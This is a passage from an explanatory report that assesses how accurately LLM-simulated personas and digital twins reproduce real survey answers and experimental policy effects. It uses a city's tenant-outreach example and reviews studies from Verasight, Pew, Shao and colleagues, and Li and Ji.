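Chopra and colleagues also adjusted β and two labour-market parameters until their model matched past data. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, use a simpler form of calibration. They simulated how people in the United Arab Emirates changed their movements under COVID-19 restrictions. Despite the title, their ten personas are invented residents, not copies of real people. The LLM receives a persona, a date and a score from 0 to 100 for how strict the restrictions were on that date. It returns six probabilities, one for each category of movement, such as going to work or visiting a park. The researchers then average each probability across the personas.

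The real data, from Google, are in different units. They give the percentage change in movement compared with the weeks before the pandemic. For each category, the researchers therefore convert the average probability *p* into a predicted change *y*:

y = α × p + β, with limits on how high or low *y* can go.

The slope α sets how many percentage points predicted movement changes for a given change in probability, and the intercept β (unrelated to the virus parameter above) shifts the whole prediction up or down. With invented values of α = 100 and β = −70, a 0.4 probability of going to work becomes a 30% fall in workplace visits. Each of the six categories has its own α and β, and a search program chose the 12 values that gave the smallest error on data from April 2020 to March 2021.

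On dates from October 2021 onwards, the average error was 78.32 without calibration and 25.75 with it. Neither figure measures how well the LLM modelled the residents, because 78.32 includes error that comes only from a difference in units, and 25.75 depends partly on the 12 fitted numbers. Only the date and the strictness score changed in the prompt from day to day. An obvious test would be to replace *p* in the formula with the strictness score, which Koaik and colleagues did not do. If the error stayed about the same, the LLM would be adding almost nothing.

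They did compare their simulation with gradient boosting, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees.

| Category | Error, gradient boosting | Error, LLM simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Retail and recreation | 23.17 | 14.42 |
| Grocery and pharmacy | 28.31 | 45.67 |
| Parks | 28.05 | 18.91 |
| Transit stations | 38.72 | 52.55 |
| Workplaces | 70.45 | 7.55 |
| Residential | 6.13 | 15.41 |
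| Average | 32.47 | 25.75 |

The LLM simulation did best in three of the six categories, but its overall lead depends on workplaces. Without that category, the average error would be 29.4 for the LLM simulation and 24.9 for gradient boosting. Gradient boosting's 70-point error on workplaces may mean that something went wrong with the method there. The researchers mention an even simpler baseline, predicting that tomorrow will be the same as today, but report no result for it. They tested only ten dates, so the comparison is tentative.

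Varied personas seem to have helped. With a single persona and the same calibration, the error was 32.15, about the same as for gradient boosting.

### Twelve million households

The University of Hong Kong's S²-MAS simulator is best known for its figure of 500 million households, which is the number of personas in its library. In the main experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues ran 12 million of them, which took 14 graphics processors just under four hours. The simulator is fast because it uses YN-mini, a small language model that only scores the options on a list and was trained on 2.9 million survey examples. YN-mini gave the right answer for 74.6% of new cases, compared with 71.8% for always choosing the most common answer to each question. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose LLM, scored 69.3% on a sample where YN-mini scored 74.7%.

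In the experiment, each household could put off a purchase of 20,000 yuan or borrow half or all of the price. The researchers then raised both the price and the credit limit to 30,000 yuan, and average spending over a year rose by 2,887 yuan. Part of the increase is automatic, since a household that borrows the full price both times spends 10,000 yuan more. Another part is odd, because 859 households aged 55 to 64 put off the cheaper purchase but made the more expensive one, although a loan could cover the full price in both cases.

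All 2.36 million households aged 65 or over put off the purchase both times. Li, Wang and colleagues say this age pattern needs checking against real demand before anyone uses it in a forecast. In a smaller test, the same change raised spending by 17,148 yuan when the questions were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese.

The researchers also tried to predict the spending of 1,060 real households in the year of China's 2018 income tax cut. The models simulated only four months, and each household's earlier spending filled in the other eight. Even so, YN-mini was wrong by an average of 72,430 yuan, compared with 52,421 for assuming that spending would not change. A larger model, YN-master-9B, did 2% better than that assumption, but its average forecast was 20% too low. If households spend at least some of a tax cut, both models also got the direction of its effect wrong. The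 cut gave the average household about 221 yuan over the period, and in response YN-mini's households reduced their spending by 2,006 yuan and YN-master-9B's by 904.

### Why more agents do not remove bias

Running all 500 million households would correct none of these errors. A simulation's error has two parts. Noise is random variation between one set of answers and the next, and it shrinks as the number of answers grows. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, and it doesn't shrink. If a share *p* of simulated people say yes, the simulation asks *n* of them independently, and *p* differs from the true share by *b*, then

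average squared error = b² + p(1 − p)/n.

Only the second term contains *n*. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) illustrate the problem in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* with a true share of 40% and a simulated share of 60%. The usual 95% confidence interval around the simulated share would be roughly as follows.

| Simulated answers | 95% interval | Contains the true 40%? |
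|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% to 81% | Yes |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | No |
| 10,000 | 59% to 61% | No |
| 12 million | 59.97% to 60.03% | No |

The extra answers make the estimate look more reliable without correcting its error. The two language versions of the Hong Kong test have the same problem. Their 95% intervals run from 14,819 to 19,601 yuan in English and from 639 to 1,825 yuan in Chinese. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong about real households, but a reader could not tell this from either interval alone.

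Huang and colleagues propose limiting the number of simulated answers. To set the limit, they take similar questions that real people have already answered and find the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the real result for most of those questions. For yes-or-no questions, the limit also estimates how many real respondents would provide as much information as the LLM. If the limit were 50 for questions like the city's, the city would learn about as much from 10,000 simulated tenants as from a survey of 50 real ones.

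## Checking whether simulated people answer like real ones

The city has to ask some real tenants the same questions and compare the answers, because the simulation's own figures can't show that a result of 60% should have been 40%. Statistical realism is how closely the two sets of answers match in their averages, their spread and the differences between groups. A single accuracy figure is never enough, because a simulation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

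### What to measure

The topline is the result for the whole population, such as the share of all tenants who would book an advice session. For a question with *K* possible answers, the usual measure of topline error is

mean absolute error = (1/K) × Σ |simulated share − real share|, summed over the answers.

Suppose 50% of real tenants say yes, 35% say no and 15% don't know, while the simulated shares are 58%, 40% and 2%. The differences are 8, 5 and 13 points, so the average error is 8.7 points.

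A second survey of real people would not match the first exactly, so a simulation should not be expected to have zero error. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, estimate how much difference to expect from chance. They wrote the report for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in simulated ones failing. They drew 100 random samples of 1,000 people from their real interviews and measured how far each sample fell from the full results. The average difference, which they call the "sampling floor", is about 1.3 points for an evenly split yes-or-no question. If a simulation's error is far above this floor, chance can't explain it.

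A simulation's overall result can also be correct even when its results for separate groups are wrong, because the errors cancel out. In this invented example, half of the tenants work during the day, and the table gives the share of each group that would book a session.

| | Daytime workers | Other tenants | All tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tenants | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Simulation A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
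| Simulation B | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Both simulations match the overall figure exactly but are off by 20 points for each group. Simulation A shrinks the difference between the groups, so the city would see no reason to offer evening sessions, while simulation B exaggerates it, so the city might give up on daytime workers altogether. Measuring subgroup error reveals both problems, but the analyst should also report the direction of the error to distinguish them.

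Simulated people may be too alike even when every group's average is right. Suppose real tenants rate their trust in the city from 1 to 5, with equal numbers choosing each score, so their average is 3. If every simulated tenant answers 3, the average matches, but none of them distrusts the city, so the simulation can't show how distrustful tenants would react to the letter. Comparing standard deviations reveals the problem, since the standard deviation is 1.4 for the real tenants and 0 for the simulated ones.

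"Don't know" answers need a separate check because analysts often drop them before calculating percentages. If real tenants split 40% yes, 40% no and 20% don't know, and simulated tenants split evenly between yes and no, the two groups look identical once the "don't know" answers are dropped. That hides the undecided tenants, who may be the ones a letter could persuade. In Verasight's first test, even the best LLM almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). A builder can prompt for more of these answers, as Morris and colleagues did in the June 2026 test when they told the LLM to expect 18% to 35% "don't know" answers on obscure policy questions. A realistic share is then only weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the prompt supplied it.

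All of these checks take one question at a time, so they miss how answers to different questions are related. The city may want to know whether tenants who distrust their landlord also avoid advice sessions. A simulation could get the level of distrust and the number of bookings right and still get that connection wrong. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested 28 LLMs for this problem using 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The correlations between the personas' answers differed from those in the survey.

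Stability is the easiest property to test because the test requires no human data. The builder rewords the prompt, reorders it or switches to a newer version of the LLM, and checks whether the results hold. Results may also change when the builder changes nothing. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* cites evidence that one prompt gave different results over three months. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes two more checks that need no human data. The simulated opinion of an "average" person should fall between the opinions of the population's groups, and the differences between groups should match what people who know the subject expect. Failing these checks is a good reason to stop, but passing them proves little because a simulation can be consistently wrong.

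### What "85% accuracy" means

The best-known result in favour of simulated people is the 85% accuracy of Park's interview-based twins, which ran on GPT-4o. It is easy to misread as the share of answers they got right, but it is a ratio:

relative accuracy = share of a person's answers that the twin matches ÷ share of those answers that the person repeats two weeks later.

In an invented example, people repeat 80% of their answers when asked again and their simulated twins match 68%, so the relative accuracy is 68 ÷ 80 = 85%. The division is reasonable because a twin shouldn't be expected to match answers that people don't repeat themselves. But the ratio doesn't show whether the errors favour one side. If most of the twins' wrong answers were too favourable to a policy, the simulation would overstate overall support for it.

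The check also needs a baseline. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides one in the broadest published test of digital twins. The researchers created each twin by giving GPT-4.1 a real person's answers to 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background. The twins and the real people then took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, fairness, news and job choices, with 164 outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance.

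For each outcome, they calculated

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the person's answer and the twin's ÷ width of the scale).

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 4 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The twins averaged 0.75. In an earlier study of the same people, their own repeated answers scored 0.82, although on different tasks. Dividing 0.75 by 0.82 gives a relative accuracy of 92%, but random answers scored 0.63, or 77% on the same ratio. Park's team scored survey answers as matches or misses, which gives guessing less credit, so this baseline doesn't apply to the 85%. It still shows why a buyer should ask what random answers, or a very simple persona, would have scored.

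Twins that knew only 14 facts about a person, such as age, income and party, were about as accurate as twins with the full set of answers. The extra detail did help in telling people apart. With the full set, the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones was about 0.2, which is low but higher than with the 14 facts alone. On one question about feeling a lack of control, the extra detail raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. To match the twins' overall correlation, a standard machine-learning method would have needed the answers of about 180 real participants in each new study.

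Park's team reported a higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure by predicting which statements are popular in general, even if it captures nothing specific to the individual. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, which is more relevant to predicting which tenants will book a session.

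The twins were of little use for estimating group averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking about ten people. A city that only wanted an average would get a more accurate one by phoning 20 randomly chosen tenants. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

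The twins were least reliable on political subjects, and more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Tenants in arrears are unlikely to have high incomes, so the twins' average accuracy probably overstates how well they would represent the tenants this policy is for. Realistic answers also don't guarantee accurate effects. In the earlier study of the same people, twins with a relative accuracy of 88% reproduced only about half of the experimental effects the researchers tested.

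### Tests against opinion polls

In September 2026 Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center, which itself surveys real people, published a comparison of digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. The twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith 2026, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, a chapter of the same study). A city using such twins would be in the position of simulation B, seeing sharper conflict between groups, and more agreement within each one, than really exists.

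Verasight's tests are useful because they continue over several generations of LLMs.

| Published | LLM | What it had to predict | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | Approval of President Trump | About 4 points |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 52 questions on six topics | 14.5 points |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 16 mostly political questions | 6.6 points |
| November 2026 | GPT-6-sol | Margins in 14 Senate elections | 8.3 points |

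The rows can't be read as a trend, because the questions changed each time. In the first test, the researchers described 1,500 real respondents to the LLM and asked it to answer for them. Its overall figure for Trump's approval was tolerably accurate, but it recorded about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him, and errors for small groups reached 30 points. On a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes can be built, the simulation put the wrong side ahead. GPT-4o-mini did best of the five OpenAI models in that test, and Verasight notes that two later models, o3 and GPT-5, did worse.

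The January test is more relevant to most policy work because it covered topics beyond politics. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) found an average error of 12.1 points on political questions and 23.4 on health care. GPT-5.2 did best where party loyalty predicts the answer. It was off by 2.5 points on limits to Black Lives Matter protests, but by 30 on whether people had personally received inadequate medical care. Governments often survey people to learn about this kind of experience, which is hard to predict from someone's age, race and party.

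Morris and Leff left multiple-answer questions out of the averages because the LLM did so badly on them. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of real respondents had ticked. If the city asked simulated tenants to tick everything that might keep them from a session, it could miss a common obstacle.

By June, Verasight's researchers were trying to give the method its best chance. They took 1,000 people from census records and used about 15,000 of the company's own interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, past vote, finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to choose each answer. The error was 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress and 2.1 on Trump's approval, both close to the error expected from sampling alone. It was 11.0 points on how to balance taxes and social spending, and 12.8 on how much people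 had heard about an American military strike in Venezuela that happened after the model was trained.

Asking the LLM to reason step by step about each person reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT with Claude left the error almost unchanged. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers worse, because the agents treated the news as an instruction and converged on it. Pasting in the latest headlines to keep a simulation up to date can therefore make it less accurate.

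Errors were much larger within parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulation moved Democrats' and Republicans' answers towards an even split, as simulation A did, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated group differences. The personas may be partly responsible, because Morris and colleagues at Verasight predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models. This could produce Democrats who held conservative opinions or had voted for Trump. They estimate that errors in these predicted traits account for about 3.6 of the 6.6 points of overall error. Taking party and ideology from the same real person would avoid such mismatches.

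The November test is the strongest in one respect, because nobody could have known the answers when the simulation ran. Five weeks before the 2026 midterms, the researchers had GPT-6-sol estimate the votes of 1,000 personas in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. Measured against preliminary results, the simulation's typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. (An 8-point error in the margin means about 4 points in each candidate's share.) The simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners and the polls predicted 10, while random guessing would get about seven.

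The simulation overestimated Republicans by 5.7 points on average, and the polls by 3.8. Correcting each for its average lean reduces the typical errors to about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. With only 14 races, the remaining gap is too small to show that polls capture differences between states better. Verasight also found that the simulation got the direction of most differences between groups right but understated their size. It was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

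An election is a favourable case for simulation because it has two main options, a lot of news coverage and strong party loyalties, whereas few people have written about a city's new repayment plan for tenants.

### Rare groups and the order of the prompt

One argument for simulated respondents is that they could stand in for people whom surveys rarely reach. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a draft study by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), tested this among other things. It compared about 30 LLMs with a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans on 30 policy questions, including abortion, guns, health care and trade.

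Claude 3 Haiku was the best at predicting individuals, with 72% of answers correct. Always guessing the more popular answer would have scored about 57%. On toplines, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest average error, at 8.2 points, and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, was slightly worse, at 9.0. GPT-5 mini, at 14.0, did worse than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 10.2. A newer LLM doesn't always simulate people better, so a builder has to repeat the checks after every change of model. Republicans were the hardest party to predict for every LLM except GPT-5 mini, which was slightly worse on independents.

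For rare groups, the study gives detailed results for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Group | People in the survey | Average error | Issues with the right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 17,673 | 10.3 points | 80% |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 points | 80% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 90% |
| Black independents | 514 | 18.9 points | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 50% |

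Shor and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the LLM performs substantially worse for less common groups such as Black Republicans. The average error for Black Republicans was a little smaller than for Republicans as a whole, so party seems to matter more than rarity. But the LLM correctly predicted which side most Black Republicans took on only half of the issues, no better than guessing. The two measures can differ because a small error is enough to reverse a majority when opinion is evenly divided. An error of 27 points is far too large for a simulation to replace interviews with a hard-to-reach group.

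The same researchers tested whether reordering the facts in a persona changes the simulated answers. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the details of 200 respondents in 100 random orders. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%, depending on the order. On 13 of the 30 issues, the highest and lowest results were at least 10 percentage points apart.

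Those are the extremes of 100 attempts, and a typical reordering changed the result much less. The standard deviation was between 1.3 and 4 points, depending on the issue. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, so a builder who repeats this test should also run one fixed order many times to measure that variation. If reordering adds several points of variation, a 2-point advantage for one letter over another isn't meaningful.

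### Why simulated people differ from real ones

LLMs learn from text, which covers some opinions and experiences more than others. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's popularity, but few tenants write about how they decided whether to open a letter from the city. Those who do seldom mention their age, income and race, so an LLM has little text to learn from about how such decisions differ between groups. This would explain why the errors in Verasight's tests were smallest on familiar political questions and largest on personal experience.

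A second cause is the training that turns a raw LLM into a helpful assistant. People rate its answers, and the developer adjusts the LLM to produce more of what they prefer. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared Pew's surveys with GPT-3 and with InstructGPT, a version tuned this way. The tuned version matched the surveys less well, according to the summary in *AI-generated survey data*. This training may also help explain the missing "don't know" answers, because a good assistant tries to answer even when a survey respondent could say they have no opinion.

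Personas add a third problem because a short list of traits encourages stereotyping. Shor and colleagues found that LLMs rely heavily on a person's party and much less on other characteristics. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats support a measure. An LLM that gives every persona the most common answer for its party will report 100% and 0%, which makes each party look unanimous and widens the gap from 20 points to 100. This could produce both of Pew's findings, the exaggerated differences between groups and the nearly universal answers.

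Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson call the loss of variety within a group "flattening". Shor and colleagues summarize that work as showing that LLMs misrepresent the range of views among people who share an identity, and so oversimplify the group. Both the overall result and the group's average can hide this completely. Tenants could then get a policy designed for a stereotype, such as an older tenant who can't use a website.

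Each cause may have a partial remedy. Asking the LLM for the probability of each answer allows for disagreement within a group, but when Verasight's researchers did this in June, their simulation understated the differences between parties. More detailed personas can help distinguish individuals, although Peng and colleagues found no improvement in group averages. Further training on survey data might reduce the remaining errors. However, Morris and colleagues point out that for a new event, someone would first have to run the survey that the simulation was meant to replace.

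## Checking simulated effects against real experiments

A simulation could match the share of tenants who end up in court exactly and still be wrong about how many of those cases an advice session would prevent. To check a simulated effect, researchers can simulate an experiment that has already been run on real people, without using its result, and then compare the two treatment effects.

### The best results so far

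The strongest evidence that an LLM can predict effects is the GPT-4 study by Hewitt's team, published in *Nature* in July 2026 with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author. The final version covers 469 effects from 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of an American, the text that one group of participants had read, and the question that followed. They repeated this for a representative mix of people and for each group in the experiment, then predicted the effect by subtracting GPT-4's average answer for one group from its average for another.

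In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, which rose to 0.91 after adjustment for measurement error. For studies not yet published when GPT-4's training data ended, the correlation was 0.90.

The *Nature* version adds a harder test, on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy compares many interventions in one large experiment, much as an official might need to compare a long list of possible letters. The correlations were lower on this test, but about as high as those for experts' pooled forecasts.

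Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The city could do this with little effort by asking its caseworkers for forecasts before showing them the simulated result. Bickley also notes that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants. But in several tests of survey answers, Republicans were the hardest group to simulate, so the groups whose answers an LLM predicts best are not necessarily the ones whose reactions it predicts best.

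Interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, are harder to predict than main effects. *The AI interviewer*, a study of LLMs as interviewers, summarises an attempt by other researchers to rerun 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The attempt recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In the city's case, an advice session might help tenants with small debts but not those with large ones. If a simulation missed that difference, the city could have the right estimate of the average effect and still send caseworkers to the wrong tenants.

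### Right order, wrong size

According to Bickley, GPT-4 predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones. The correlation doesn't show this because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. Yet an error of this size can make a prediction no more accurate than assuming no effect. If the advice session really prevents 2 court cases per 100 tenants, forecasts of 4 and 0 are both off by 2.

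Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, show how much this matters in practice. They went back to the data from the 70 experiments and took the 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. They then asked how much better GPT-4 did than someone who predicts no effect every time:

skill = 1 − (average squared error of GPT-4 ÷ average squared error of always predicting zero).

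Skill is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting zero effect. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the real effects but a skill of only 0.10. When the researchers rescaled each experiment's predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments, skill rose to 0.66.

GPT-4 could therefore predict fairly well which messages work better, but its raw estimates were hardly more accurate than predicting no effect for every message. A commissioner who is shown a high correlation should also ask for the skill, with and without rescaling. Rescaling requires results from real experiments similar enough that the simulation exaggerates their effects to the same degree.

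### Realistic answers with wrong effects

A simulation with realistic answers doesn't necessarily have realistic effects. Builders tend to assume it does when no comparable experiment exists, so they rely on statistical realism instead. Some invented results for the city show why that assumption is unreliable.

| | Go to court without the session | Go to court with the session | Cases prevented per 100 tenants |
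|---|---|---|---|
| Real tenants | 30% | 28% | 2 |
| Simulation C | 31% | 26% | 5 |
| Simulation D | 45% | 43% | 2 |

Simulation C looks far more realistic, because both of its shares are within 2 points of the truth. But the session has to prevent 3 cases per 100 tenants to be worth its cost, and simulation C would persuade the city to buy it. Simulation D is wrong by 15 points in both conditions and exactly right about the effect. The reason is that

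error in the effect = error with the policy − error without it.

The error in a simulated policy effect is the error in the simulated outcome with the policy minus the error in the outcome without it, so equal errors cancel and errors in opposite directions add up. A check that uses only people who have not experienced the policy measures only the error in the outcome without it.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested the assumption by measuring realism and effects on the same simulated people. It used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 climate interventions or none. One intervention told people how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and another asked them to write a letter to future generations. Participants then reported how strongly they believed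 in climate change and supported climate policies, and could do a task to have up to eight trees planted.

Each simulated person had the profile of a real participant, including age, education, household possessions and political views. Those in the intervention groups also read the intervention. The researchers put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the LLMs with two ordinary regressions, statistical formulas that predict an answer from a person's characteristics.

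| | Average error on a person's answers | Average error on treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Three LLMs | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |
| LLM error ÷ regression error | 1.07 | 2.10 |

The LLMs were almost as good as the regressions on realism, but their errors on effects were about twice as large, so checking realism alone would not have revealed the larger errors.

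The ratio of 2.10 needs careful interpretation. Li and Ji fitted the regressions, but not the LLMs, to human data, and a city would have no such data for an untried policy. The LLMs were also small or old (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), and larger or newer ones might do better. Finally, the measured effects are uncertain, because 59,508 people spread over 62 countries and 12 conditions leave only about 80 in each group. Even a perfect prediction of the true effects would therefore show some error.

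Those reservations apply less to the link between the two kinds of error, which Li and Ji set out to test. Across countries, the correlation between error on answers and error on effects was just 0.10. Only Chile, China and Portugal were among both the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini's answers were most realistic and the ten where its simulated effects were most accurate. Two further climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in total, showed no consistent link either.

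### Choosing a prompt by its realism

Simulation builders usually try several prompts and keep the one whose answers look most like real answers. Li and Ji followed this procedure, testing a range of prompts on 5,093 people from the group that received no intervention. This let them check how realistic the answers were, but not how accurate the simulated effects would be. They then used two of the prompts in the full experiment.

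One approach gave the LLM the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental group. The other had it first infer the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation, and then predict the answer.

The prompt with six examples produced the most realistic answers with all three LLMs, so a builder following the usual procedure of selecting for realism would have chosen it over the others. But it increased the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations of LLM and outcome. For tree planting, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points and Gemini's from 16.4 to 36.7. The step-by-step prompt had a mixed effect on realism, but it reduced the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations, to an overall average of 5.4 to 5.8 points.

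In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained LLMs to simulate people, using 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies entirely absent from its training data, their best model's answers were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. Data from experiments should be more useful for this training than ordinary surveys, because they show how people answer both with and without an intervention. But the 36% measures how much more realistic the answers became, so someone who wants to compare policies with such a model still needs to check how much its estimates of policy effects improved.

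Li and Ji recommend choosing models and prompts by their accuracy on measured effects, where these exist. They also recommend reporting results separately for each kind of outcome and intervention. An average over beliefs, policy support and tree planting would have hidden that the largest errors were in tree planting, the only one of the three that required participants to act.

### The gap between attitudes and behaviour

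Many people who care about the climate do little about it, and some who plant trees have other reasons. The simulated participants' actions matched their opinions much more closely than real people's do. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was 0.11. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the six examples and 0.75 with step-by-step reasoning, even though the researchers had asked about each outcome separately.

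The gap between approving of something and doing it matters for any policy that works through persuasion. A tenant may think an advice session is a good idea, intend to book one, and never do so. If simulated tenants book whenever they approve, the simulation will overestimate how much a leaflet that improves opinions of the session would increase bookings.

Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite. The simulated effects on belief and policy support generally shifted in the expected direction, but the effects on tree planting followed no clear pattern. The LLM was sensitive to an argument's content when predicting what people think, but not when predicting what they do. A builder can repeat this test without human data by reversing the message of a letter and checking whether simulated bookings fall. If they don't, the simulated effect of the original letter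 is unreliable. Even if they do, the size of the effect could still be wrong.

Telling the LLM that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes does not reliably reduce its errors, because such a general warning doesn't specify how much a particular intervention will change what people do. When Li and Ji added this warning, the error on tree planting fell by 2.1 points for one intervention, hardly changed for another, and rose by 8.1 points for a third, in which people imagined their future selves.

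The step-by-step reasoning prompt produced the most accurate effects overall, but the least realistic link between belief and action. The link was probably too tight because the prompt told the LLM to derive actions from values and beliefs. A builder who chose this prompt for its better average accuracy would still have reason to distrust its predictions of behaviour.

### When a prediction of no effect also passes

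Suppose that a builder does have a real experiment to compare with, and the simulated effect comes out close to the real one. An equivalence test is the usual way to decide whether it is close enough. The analyst fixes a margin in advance, and the simulation passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects lies entirely within that margin. With *E* for the difference, SE for its standard error and δ for the margin, the simulation passes if

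|E| + 1.645 × SE < δ.

Researchers often measure effects in standard deviations of the outcome to compare experiments that use different scales. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations is 2 points.

The trouble is that many real effects are small. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend trying the test first on a zero reference, a dummy prediction that the intervention has no effect. The difference between zero and the human effect is simply the human effect, so the zero reference passes if

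|human effect| + 1.645 × standard error of the human effect < δ.

If the human effect is 0.08 standard deviations, its standard error is 0.05 and the margin is 0.20, then 0.08 + 1.645 × 0.05 = 0.162, which is less than the margin. A prediction of no effect would therefore pass, so passing does not show that the simulated agents responded to the intervention. The analyst can work this out before running the simulation, because the formula uses only human data.

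A margin of 0.13 would be stricter, and the zero reference would fail it. Suppose the simulated effect is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.02. It differs from the human effect by 0.02, with a standard error of √(0.02² + 0.05²) = 0.054. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the difference gives 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.054 = 0.109, which is below the margin, so the simulation passes. This pass is informative because a simulation with no true effect would pass only about 3% of the time.

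The human experiment's standard error limits how small the margin can be. Simulating more people reduces only the simulation's standard error, so even a perfect match cannot pass with a margin below 1.645 × 0.05 = 0.082. Shao and colleagues call this limit the precision floor. If the city offered the advice session to 5,000 tenants and compared them with 5,000 others, and about 30% of tenants ended up in court, the standard error of the measured effect would be about 0.9 percentage points and the floor about 1.5 points. Confirming that a simulation was accurate to within 1 point would require a larger trial.

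Applying these tests to the 156 comparisons from the GPT-4 study, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, gives the following results.

| Prediction | Passes, out of 156 | Passes where the zero reference fails, out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reference | 72 | 0 |
| A simulation that ignores the intervention but varies as randomly as GPT-4 | 61.4 expected | 1.58 expected |
| GPT-4 | 58 | 16 |

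GPT-4 passed slightly fewer comparisons than the zero reference, a simulation that ignored the intervention. Of GPT-4's 58 passes, 42 were on comparisons that the zero reference also passed. The useful evidence is in the last column, which covers the 84 comparisons where predicting no effect failed. GPT-4 passed 16 of these, about ten times as many as chance would produce. Its predictions clearly responded to the interventions, as its high correlation suggests, but they seldom matched the size of the effect closely enough to pass these comparisons.

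The simulation shared 42 of its 58 passes (72%) with the zero reference. So many of the real effects are small that even a simulation that reproduced every human result, with GPT-4's random variation added, would share about half of its passes with that reference. The 72% should therefore be compared with about half rather than with zero.

Two other scoring methods have the same weakness. Some studies count how often a simulation and an experiment agree on whether an effect is statistically significant. The human result was not significant in 93 of the 156 comparisons, so always predicting no effect would agree 60% of the time. GPT-4's results agreed in 91 or 110 comparisons, depending on how the researchers calculated standard errors. Choosing the margin after seeing the predictions is even worse. If analysts can pick the most favorable margin for each comparison, a simulation that ignores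 the intervention would appear to beat the zero reference about 49 times, compared with 63 for GPT-4.

### A newer LLM that underestimates

Shao and colleagues also simulated two published experiments with a recent LLM, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the first, some of the 4,003 American participants read that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming, and the rest did not. The second gave 3,361 people in 11 countries a similar figure for their own country. Both measured whether the message made participants more willing to speak up about the climate.

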